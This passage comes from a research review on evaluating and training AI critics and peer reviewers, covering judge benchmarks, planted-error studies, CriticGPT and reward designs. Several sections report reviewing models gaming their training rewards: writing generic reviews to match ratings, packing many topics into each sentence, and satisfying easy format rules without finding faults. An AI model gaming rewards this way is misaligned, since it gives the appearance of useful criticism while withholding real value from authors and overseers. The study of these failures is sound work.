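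The trained judge might have learned to recognise the wording of bad critiques in this dataset, so the researchers had it score paraphrased versions. Its scores hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the untrained judge. That rules out explanations that depend on exact wording, but other superficial cues would remain after paraphrasing. For example, calling an argument oversimplified is the same stock objection as saying it lacks "nuance".

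Translation into Mandarin gave less consistent results. The trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, possibly because training had stopped too early. When the researchers trained the judge for longer in one division, its error on the Mandarin versions fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055.

The untrained judge's scores also barely changed when the researchers paraphrased the critiques. The judge would have looked robust on that test, even though it gave top marks to some of the worst critiques in the dataset.

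The gap between 29% and 10% may come from how the dataset's creators chose the critiques rather than from a general preference for models' writing. They had automated judges score a large number of model-written critiques, and picked many that the best judges disagreed about or rated highly, sometimes wrongly. So the bad critiques they picked were more likely than usual to fool a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak, because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

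### Scores on the current leaderboard

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and its creators now publish a leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

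*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this score with two others. Judging critiques counts for 60% of the index, the consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences for 20%, and questions on decision theory for 20%. The highest realistic total is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 ± 2.1. The best models were near the maximum on decision theory but well below 85 at judging critiques. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the limit on judging critiques around mid-2027.

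A judge whose ratings correlate highly with experts' can still be too generous. If its ratings were each exactly 0.2 higher than the experts', the correlation would still be perfect. Anyone who wants to discard critiques below a fixed score would have to check for this separately.

### Comparing criticisms with a list

Other automated measures use a judge to compare a critique with a list of points it should make. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version for critiques of models' answers to questions. GPT-4 split each critique into its smallest pieces of information. Precision was the share of those pieces that were true, and recall was the share of a reference critique's points that the critique being judged covered.

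GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, so recall partly measured agreement with GPT-4. But its verdicts on individual pieces of a critique matched those of human annotators 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. It judged truth more accurately when it first wrote out a reference answer to the question, but a research paper has no short reference answer to use in this way.

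*Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of weaknesses from the human reviews of each paper. Precision is the share of weaknesses raised by the AI reviewer that a human reviewer also raised. Recall is the share of the weaknesses raised by one human reviewer that the AI reviewer also raised, using whichever human reviewer gives the highest share. On 1,000 conference papers, GPT-5.2 had 19% precision and 42% recall, while Llama 3.1 70B, a much older model, had 26% precision but only 16% recall.

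This kind of precision counts a fault that nobody else noticed as a false alarm, while a request for more baselines will often match someone else's. But in the *Nature*-family study, most of the AI criticisms that no human had raised were correct, so GPT-5.2's 19% precision is a poor measure of how often it was wrong.

Li and colleagues also score the questions in a review. A question gets credit if it asks the authors to explain something that is in the paper or to add something that isn't. Llama 3.1 70B got the highest score, 0.54, while human experts got 0.45. Almost any request for another experiment would count, since the paper won't already contain it.

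### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues turned their expert study into an automated benchmark, PeerReview Bench, so they could repeat it on new models without the experts. An AI judge applies the scientists' three tests to each of an AI reviewer's criticisms, and precision is the share that passes all three. Recall is the share of the best human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raised, counting as best those that two scientists both judged to pass all three tests.

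They first checked how often AI judges agreed with the scientists on 908 criticisms. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were close to the scientists' agreement with each other:

| Test | Two scientists | Claude Opus 4.7 and a scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Significance | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| Sufficient evidence | 88.0% | 85.6% |

But the scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct (estimated from their agreement and kappa), so a judge that called every criticism correct would agree with them slightly more often than Claude did.

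The benchmark's scores for 78 of the papers give more reason for caution. The scientists had already rated reviews by three of the models, which makes it possible to compare their verdicts with the AI judge's:

| AI reviewer | Passed all three tests (scientists) | Precision (AI judge) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
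| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | not rated | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not rated | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not rated | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |

The AI judge put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini by 36 points, while the scientists put it ahead by 10. Counting marginally significant criticisms as passes wouldn't remove the discrepancy, because the scientists' figures would then be 78% and 71%. The judge may have scored newly written reviews, and the sets of papers differ slightly, but neither seems likely to explain the discrepancy. The judge and GPT-5.2 may apply similar standards for what matters in a paper, or the way GPT-5.2 presents its evidence may affect the judge's scores. Until scientists rate GPT-5.4's criticisms, its 93.8% is better read as one automated judge's approval rate than as the share of its criticisms that are substantive.

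Recall depends partly on how many criticisms an AI reviewer makes. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its F1 score reached 58.6%, the highest they report.

Writing more criticisms doesn't always help. OpenAIReview, a reviewing tool running on Claude Opus 4.7, made 18.6 criticisms per paper and had a recall of 41.0%. Kim and colleagues' own system, running on the same model, had a recall of 39.0% with only 4.7 criticisms per paper, and its precision was 14 points higher.

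Recall is probably the more trustworthy of the two figures, because scientists approved every criticism on the list and the judge only has to recognise a match.

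## Can a critique be judged by the errors it finds and the corrections it brings?

Researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer reports, which avoids much of the expert work behind a list like PeerReview Bench's. If the work being critiqued has an answer anyone can check, they can also test whether following the critique improves the work. Fluent wording does little to raise a critic's score on either test.

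### Planted errors at medical journals

Callaham and colleagues (1998) used a fictitious manuscript with known flaws to test whether editors' ratings of reviewers reflect how many flaws the reviewers find. Editors at one journal rated 4,161 reviews from 1 to 5, and 124 of the reviewers also assessed the manuscript. Reviewers with higher average ratings tended to report more of the flaws (a correlation of 0.53), and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. Still, the ratings accounted for only about 28% of the variation in the number of flaws reported. Agreement between a reviewer's recommendations and the editors' decisions predicted the number of flaws found poorly, which is another reason not to judge AI reviewers by such agreement.

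Most reviewers miss most planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two kinds of training made little difference. Cochrane reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and also concludes that training may improve error detection only slightly.

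*The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier experiment in which Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into a paper and no reviewer found more than five. Reviewers also miss faults that nobody added on purpose. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest, so a low error count doesn't always mean a poor review. In the *BMJ* experiment, the error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, which can be enough to invalidate a trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. But the reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors overall, so stopping early can't explain most of the misses.

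### How many planted errors do AI reviewers find?

Three studies tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a language model to add mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments to papers from eight fields. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, at three levels of severity. In mathematics, a subtle error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation whose units make no sense.

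| Papers | Best single system | Errors found | Found by all systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 papers from eight fields | GPT-5.5 with the OpenAIReview tool | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models with the same tool) |
| 10 in psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| 15 in astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines several models | 70.6% | not reported here |
| 15 in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% | not reported here |

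Newer models would probably find more errors. The rates are far above the *BMJ* reviewers' three errors out of nine, but nobody had human reviewers look for the same errors in the same papers, and the *BMJ*'s errors may have been harder to find.

The share of errors found depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Nearly a thousand lines of instructions on what to check tripled Gemini's rate to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

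OpenReviewer, a small model fine-tuned on expert reviews, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. Its size as well as its training could explain these low rates. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn to write reviews in the right form and still miss nearly all of a paper's errors.

Tools help only if the reviewer uses them. Some of the planted errors were false claims about what a cited paper had found. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also fetch the papers but never did. In machine learning, opening the papers gave Skepthical no advantage, perhaps because the models' training covered that literature well enough for them to spot many of these errors without looking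 anything up.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. The models found nearly all of the first errors Litvak planted, and the errors became hard enough only after Litvak also deleted text. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system raised this concern. In the *Nature*-family study, AI reviewers often made the opposite mistake, claiming that a paper had left out something it contained.

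### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

The number of planted errors found measures only recall, so researchers also need to count objections to things that aren't wrong. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code, is an early case in which researchers measured both. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested it as follows:

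1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.
3. Contractors compared four critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them.

McAleese and colleagues had each critique rated from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a problem that didn't exist, and how good it was overall. They kept these ratings separate because a single score can hide a difficult choice, such as whether to prefer a critique that describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim or one that makes two trivial points and no mistakes.

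In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this error, which makes that criticism substantive. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which is close to a nitpick because the task didn't require anything else.

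CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, but it also produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

OpenAI could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

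predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which missed fewer problems but made more spurious claims. Contractors did better than the bonus alone when they started from CriticGPT's draft, often deleting some of its comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems.

Researchers have since moved from short pieces of code to whole papers, but the tension remains. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and caught 52. Nobody checked the other comments, so GPT-5.5's extra ones could be valid points about the original papers or false alarms. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made more comments (704) but caught fewer errors (66).

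Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewer on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false, but the researchers left out objections that were open to interpretation and relied on language models and automatic checks to judge the rest. Objections to mathematics were judged false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

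Users of a public version of OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had similar complaints. They voted on only 2.5% of its comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to sort the disliked comments by the likely reason. The model classed 38.5% as false alarms, 17.3% as nitpicks, 15.2% as unreasonable requests for detail, and 22.3% as correct points that the user had apparently dismissed.

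### Are planted errors like real ones?

A planted error may be easier to find than a natural one because it doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Suppose the researchers behind the reading program had analysed their data correctly, by school, and somebody changed one sentence to say they had treated pupils as independent. The tables would still show the results of the correct analysis, and a reviewer could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about grouped data. If the researchers had made the mistake themselves, the sentence and the tables would agree.

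Planted errors can also be unsuitable for judging a critique. Nguyen and colleagues used language models to plant errors, and warn that other language models may find these errors easy to notice. When the researchers checked 40 of them by hand, they judged 33 to be valid, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors. Other planted errors are too minor to matter. Zubeldia and colleagues' subtle errors include typos, which a reviewer told to raise only significant issues should ignore. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) avoids this problem by planting only errors that undermine one of a paper's key claims.

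Researchers can use natural errors instead. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 papers whose authors had admitted the mistake. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. It probably raised fewer false alarms than this suggests, because the study counted every reported error not on the list as false, though Son and colleagues think models rarely found real errors outside it.

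In June 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in proofs and equations in this collection's mathematics and computer science papers. The paper compares this result with o3's earlier 21.1%, but that figure covers every kind of error, including 27 duplicated images, none of which o3 found. With four attempts per paper, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in proofs and equations. Models have clearly improved since 2025, but by less than the comparison suggests.

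Collections of natural errors are also biased, because they contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for instance, uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. In the CriticGPT study, the natural bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find. This isn't surprising, because a person had already caught each natural bug, while contractors had designed the inserted ones to be hard to see.

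Other errors leave no trace in the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of research done by AI systems. Auditors reached the right conclusion in 53.7% of cases from the manuscript alone, and in 81.5% when they also had records of how the system did the work. If sound and flawed cases were equally common, 53.7% is barely better than guessing. So a reviewer who misses such an error may still have read the paper well.

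### A right verdict with a wrong reason

Some tests of critics don't require them to find the error. In CriticBench, a benchmark from 2024, a model reads a solution to a problem, writes an analysis and says whether the solution is correct. If the verdict is right, the critique counts as good. CriticEval, also from 2024, similarly uses the score that a critic predicts for an answer, and separately measures how well the critic can correct the answer.

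Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, show why a right verdict isn't enough. One of their problems asks for the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three tosses of a fair coin. There are eight possible outcomes, of which one has no heads and three have exactly one, so the answer is 4/8, or 1/2. A model also counted the three outcomes with exactly two heads and answered 7/8. Imagine two critiques of this solution:

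> The solution is incorrect. Two heads is not fewer than two, so the three outcomes with two heads should not count.

> The solution is incorrect. An outcome with no heads should not count, which leaves six outcomes out of eight.

Both critiques have the right verdict, so CriticBench would score both as good. But anyone who followed the second would replace the wrong answer with 3/4, which is also wrong.

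Critiques often reach the right verdict with a poor analysis. Tang and colleagues had graduate students in science and engineering examine a model's critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all the critiques had a right verdict and a poor analysis. Nearly a third of the critiques that CriticBench would rate as good were therefore poorly analyzed. Some rightly called a solution wrong but blamed the wrong step, which is the mistake the critic of the Aunt Dahlia argument made. Others rightly called a solution correct but claimed that one of its steps was mistaken.

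### Scoring a critique by the corrected answer

Tang and colleagues' own benchmark, RealCritic, requires the critic to write a corrected solution after its critique, and counts the critique as good if the final answer is right. The benchmark has 2,093 problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and about half of the solutions are already correct. A critic that approved every solution would score about 50%, and one that replaced right answers with wrong ones would lose marks.

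The table shows the share of right answers when each model solved the problems itself, after it criticised and corrected its own solutions, and after it did the same for other models' solutions:

| Model | Solving alone | Correcting its own solutions | Correcting others' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
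| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

Of the six models, only o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, improved its own solutions. The others made theirs worse overall, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. All six improved other models' solutions on average, but not in every subject. On one set of science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o's corrections reduced the share of right answers from 50% to 37%.

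All these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it measures harm as well as help. An author who follows a mistaken criticism may spoil a sound analysis, and counting the planted errors a critique finds would not detect that.

### Did the critique cause the correction?

A model may reach the right answer without help from its critique. In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the correction, and four of the six models did better solving the problems from scratch than correcting other models' solutions. Such a model could ignore its own useless critique and solve the problem itself.

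Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the model to keep every step before the first error and to change the solution only from there. They also checked 100 outputs by hand, and 98 followed the required format. The models are therefore unlikely to have openly ignored their critiques, but a model could still work out the answer first and then write a critique to match.

A better test would give the critique to a separate model, the reviser, and compare the result with what the reviser achieves after an uninformative critique. Suppose a reviser receives 100 wrong solutions under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

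| What the reviser receives | Solutions it corrects |
|---|---|
| "Please check this solution" | 30 |
| "This solution is wrong" | 42 |
| Critique from model A | 45 |
| Critique from model B | 70 |

Model A seems to have helped with 45 solutions, but the reviser could correct 42 when told only that they were wrong. Model A's analysis therefore adds only three corrections, while model B's adds 28. Testing the reviser without the analysis matters most for multiple-choice questions, because a reviser that rules out one of four options and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

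Tang and colleagues tested three models on wrong solutions only, and the models corrected 37.5% to 41.5% of them. Even in this test, the researchers didn't compare that result with how many the models would have corrected after being told only "this is wrong".

Researchers could also give the reviser a critique of a different problem, as Liang and colleagues did when they swapped feedback between papers. If the reviser does equally well with the swapped critique, the original contributed nothing specific to the problem. Researchers should also run the same conditions on some correct solutions, to see how often each critique leads the reviser to make them wrong. The choice of reviser also affects the results, because a very strong one will repair most solutions without help, while a very weak one may fail to follow good advice.

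OpenAI gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs written for the same difficult competition problem passed its tests and which failed. Critiques from an early critic model did not significantly improve their choices. The model could find bugs that people had planted in ordinary code, but not the bugs that made the competition programs fail.

### Criticisms with no single correction

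Scoring by correction works best when there is one right answer, but many good criticisms of papers have several acceptable remedies. The reading study could compare the schools' average scores or use a model that allows for differences between schools. The two methods may give slightly different p-values, but either would answer the objection. If the program had run in only one school, there would be no correction to score.

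Arguments are even harder because the same objection can lead to different revisions. A writer who accepts that approval voting sometimes rewards strategy could drop the claim about honest voting, limit it to certain elections, or keep it and argue that other systems are worse. Someone then has to judge whether the revised argument is better, and polish in the revision may sway them as easily as polish in the critique.

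For such work, researchers can still ask experts whether a revision made with the critique is sounder than one made after a bare request to improve the text, without telling them how each was made. This would show whether the critique helped, but would take about as much expert time as judging the critique directly. Checking the corrected answer takes much less effort in mathematics and programming, where a program can do it, and developers in these fields have also begun to use the result as a reward for training critics.

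## Why can training teach a model to write generic reviews?

No program can check most criticisms of a scientific paper, so developers who train models to review papers reward something easier to measure, such as how closely a model's ratings match those of human reviewers. Several of these rewards give a generic comment at least as much credit as a substantive one.

### When does the safe comment earn more?

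As a made-up example, suppose a model can make one of two comments on a paper. The generic one, such as a request for stronger baselines, is true of 95% of papers but worth only 0.1 to the authors when true. The specific one, such as the objection about schools, is true 80% of the time and worth 1 when true.

If the reward is 1 for a true comment and 0 for a false one, the generic comment gets 0.95 on average and the specific one gets 0.80. Training on this reward pushes the model towards the generic comment, although the specific one is on average about eight times as useful to authors.

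Now suppose that a true comment earns its value to the authors and a false one costs 0.5:

- specific: 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.70
- generic: 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.07

The specific comment now earns ten times as much, but it is false four times as often, so its lead shrinks as the penalty for a false claim grows. If that penalty exceeds about 4.7, the generic comment earns more again.

At that penalty, both comments lose points on average, so a model allowed to write nothing would do better than with either. With these numbers, the specific comment is the best choice up to a penalty of 4, and writing nothing is best above that. A heavy penalty for mistakes therefore favours generic comments only if the model has to write something, as most review forms require.

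The balance also depends on how often the model's specific comments are right:

| Specific comments that are true | Penalty above which the generic comment earns more |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 16.1 |
| 95% | None |

The same reward could thus make a weak model's criticism cautious and a strong model's specific. Real rewards are cruder than this, because measuring whether a criticism is true or how valuable it is takes a lot of work.

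### A reward for matching the rating

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to review machine-learning papers. They first fine-tuned it on existing reviews and then used reinforcement learning. One reward depended on how close the model's rating came to the average human rating:

rating reward = exp(−(model's rating − human average)² / 2σ²)

An exact match earns 1, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the gap grows. If σ were 1, a rating off by one point would earn 0.61, and one off by two points would earn 0.14. The researchers also deducted points for missing sections.

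This formula doesn't depend on which weaknesses the model lists. Suppose human reviewers gave the paper on the reading program an average of 4 out of 10. A review that asks for stronger baselines and ends with a 4 earns the full reward, while one that explains the fault in the significance test and ends with a 6 earns much less. Zeng and colleagues report that this reward alone led to "overly generic reviews lacking analytical depth and actionable insights".

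Ratings can become generic too. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the model gave most papers about a 6. Human averages often fell between 5 and 6, so a model that can't tell good papers from bad ones can often come close by guessing near the middle. Training on fewer papers with mid-range ratings and more with very high or low ones helped somewhat, but the model used the full scale only when it was also fine-tuned.

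To reward the text itself, Zeng and colleagues added an automated judge. It compared each review with a reference review on qualities such as factual accuracy, detail and constructiveness. The model earned 1 if the judge preferred its review and 0 otherwise, and this counted for half of the total reward. A different language model then scored reviews of 472 papers from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Fine-tuning only | With the rating reward | With the rating reward and judge |
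|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical depth | 3.99 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Actionable insights | 3.97 | 3.90 | 4.12 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Absence of invented content | 4.15 | 4.18 | 4.62 |

The rating reward clearly failed to improve the text. The table is weaker evidence that the reward made the reviews more generic, because the scores hardly changed from those after fine-tuning. The reviews may have been just as generic before the reward was applied.

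Adding the judge raised all the scores, but the model's responses also grew longer early in training. Both people and automated judges can favour longer or more polished text, so some of the gain may not reflect better criticism.

### Learning the phrases without the reasons

Fine-tuning on human reviews makes a model more likely to produce the words that reviewers wrote. Suppose 30 of every 100 reviews contain a request for more baselines, and every review also describes a fault found only in the paper under review. A model that can't find those faults can still learn that a request for baselines is a reasonable guess, because that request appears in thousands of reviews, while each fault may appear in only one.

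Human reviewers may have had good reasons each time they asked for baselines, but a model trained on their reviews can learn how often they ask without learning when the request is justified. This explanation of how imitation produces generic phrases is an inference, though results from several projects fit it.

*ActReview* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that still tended to write fluent but generic comments after fine-tuning, even though the researchers had tried to give it better examples than ordinary reviews. To create these examples, GPT-5.4 used each reviewer complaint and the authors' rebuttal to write a clearer criticism with suggested revisions. One reviewer complained that a paper didn't justify using two components together. The authors' reply helped GPT-5.4 suggest testing each component alone and then both together.

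The model's comments were much more specific after training on the rewritten reviews than after training on ordinary ones. The researchers gave each comment a specificity score based on how many sections, figures, technical abbreviations and numbers it mentioned. The average score rose from 0.27 to 0.96 for the model's criticisms, and from 0.05 to 3.31 for the evidence accompanying its suggestions. These scores show that a model trained on vague examples writes comments with few details, but they don't show that the more detailed criticisms were better.

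Imitation also seems to be a poor way to teach models to find faults. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained several reviewing systems on the same papers and tested them on 115 papers with one planted logical error each. Two systems trained only with fine-tuning found 2% and 5% of the errors, while two that were also trained with reinforcement learning found 17% and 27%. The systems differed in other ways, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

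### Rewarding similarity to human reviews

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, argue that fine-tuning teaches a model only the superficial style of human reviewers. They skipped it for the practical reason that published reviews don't record the literature searches their model had to learn to make. They also avoided automated judges, whose scores they considered unstable. Their reward instead came partly from a model that measured how closely a review resembled a human review of the same paper, and partly from rules about format, literature searches and citations.

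Rewarding a model for resembling human reviews still trains it to imitate them. If the human reviewer asked for more baselines, the model is rewarded for asking for them too, and it may get no reward for finding a serious fault that the reviewer missed.

The rules were also much easier to satisfy. The model almost reached the maximum reward for format and searches within the first 100 training steps. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, training raised the total reward by about 3.9 points, of which only about 0.3 came from greater resemblance to human reviews. Some of the rest was worthwhile, since the model learned to cite only papers it had retrieved. But a model can follow all of these rules without finding a fault in the paper.

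People noticed little improvement. They preferred the original model's reviews to human ones in 80% of comparisons, and the trained model's in 85%. All the published win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests there may have been only about 20 comparisons per model. If so, the trained model won just one more comparison than the original.

### "Additional experiments" under a general rubric

A judge with a general rubric can check whether a review recommends more experiments, but the rubric doesn't specify which experiment the paper needs. *ActReview* gives an example involving a paper on point clouds, which are sets of points that represent three-dimensional shapes. Under a general rubric, a comment earned credit for saying that more experiments or comparisons could strengthen the paper. The same comment would earn credit on almost any paper with an experiment.

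The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 write a separate rubric for each combination of paper and weakness. For the point-cloud paper, a comment earned credit for pointing out that the authors had judged one experiment only by eye, or that they hadn't tested how their method handled sharp edges, noise or missing points. Generic complaints about baselines lost credit.

GPT-5.4 wrote each rubric from several of the fine-tuned model's own attempts and two good reference answers. The attempts let it write criteria against the kinds of empty comment the model tended to produce. The rubric stayed fixed during training. A comment that broke a strict rule, for instance by inventing something about the paper, received a reward of 0. For other comments, the judge scored each criterion from 1 to 5, and the reward was a weighted average of these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

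For the reading program, a rubric might give a weight of 0.5 to noticing that the program was given to whole schools, 0.3 to explaining why that makes the p-value too small, and 0.2 to suggesting an analysis by school. The comment "The statistical analysis should be more rigorous" would get the lowest mark on all three and earn 0, while the objection about schools would earn 1.

GPT-5.4 also scored the results of training with different rewards:

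| Training | Criticisms, overall | Suggestions, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Then a general rubric | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Then a judge's direct scores | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Then a rubric for each case | 69.3 | 73.4 |

The separate rubrics did best, and the general rubric was no better overall than fine-tuning alone. But the judge that gave direct scores also used the same general criteria for every paper, and it still helped, so generality alone can't explain why the general rubric failed.

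Separate rubrics also need something close to an answer key. *ActReview* built them from real reviews and rebuttals, using only faults that authors had answered with a concrete revision. This excludes disputes about novelty and flaws that can't be fixed, which include some of the most serious criticisms. *ActReview* also tells the model which type of weakness to look for, which makes its job easier than an ordinary reviewer's.

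The model can answer "None" if the paper doesn't have a given weakness. It did so in 78.3% of 360 cases where the weakness was absent, although its training data contained no such cases. It still gave a criticism in 95.4% of the cases where the weakness was present. A reviewing model can therefore learn to withhold criticisms that don't apply while still commenting on real weaknesses, which removes one reason to write generic comments.

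### What people thought of the trained model

The best test of these rubrics used 50 newer papers. Independent reviewers identified 175 weaknesses without seeing the papers' original reviews or rebuttals. Two people then rated each model's comments from 0 to 2, without knowing which model had written them:

| Quality | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
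| The comment is technically correct | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| The suggested revision would resolve it | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| The comment is useful | 1.61 | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Reinforcement learning mainly improved the model's suggested revisions. Its criticisms were hardly more likely to identify a real weakness than before. Better suggestions are still valuable to authors, and the improvement is impressive for a model that is probably far smaller than GPT-5.1.

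Accuracy remained a weak point. People compared the trained model's criticisms with GPT-5.1's on 200 other cases. Counting ties as half, they preferred the trained model's criticisms 55.1% of the time overall, but only 49.6% of the time on technical accuracy. In the test on newer papers, 28% of the trained model's comments contained a technical error, about the same rate as for GPT-5.1.

Its most common error was to present one possible revision as strictly necessary. It did this in 17.1% of comments, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning had reduced this error, so the fine-tuning examples are a more likely source than the rubrics. Each example pairs a fault with remedies drawn from one rebuttal, even if other remedies would have worked.

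### Counting topics

Developers can also reward several qualities at once. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) aimed to train a model to write reviews that were less shallow and less full of praise. Eight parts of their reward each measured how many of a review's sentences did a particular thing, such as criticize the paper, praise it, make suggestions, or discuss its methods or results. A ninth measured how many words the review shared with the paper.

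They trained one version of the model with equal weights for all nine parts. Its reviews earned 3.88 on average, compared with 1.65 for human reviews. The separate scores show how it did this:

| Share of sentences with | Human reviewers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Importance and relevance | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Results and discussion | 0.19 | 0.59 |
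| Suggestions | 0.18 | 0.55 |

A sentence that covers several topics counts towards each of them. The eight shares therefore add up to the average number of topics per sentence, which was about 3.8 for the model and 1.6 for the human reviewers. A model can earn a high reward by writing sentences that cover several topics but would fit almost any paper, such as "The results are promising and address an important problem, but the method could be explained more clearly".

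Dividing by the number of sentences stops the model from gaining by writing more sentences, but it encourages the model to pack more topics into each one. The model also praised papers in a far larger share of its sentences than human reviewers did, although the project was partly meant to reduce excessive praise.

The published examples mix specific and generic criticism. In one high-scoring review, the model points to a particular theorem that is hard to follow, but it also writes, "The experiments could have been better organized with clearer descriptions".

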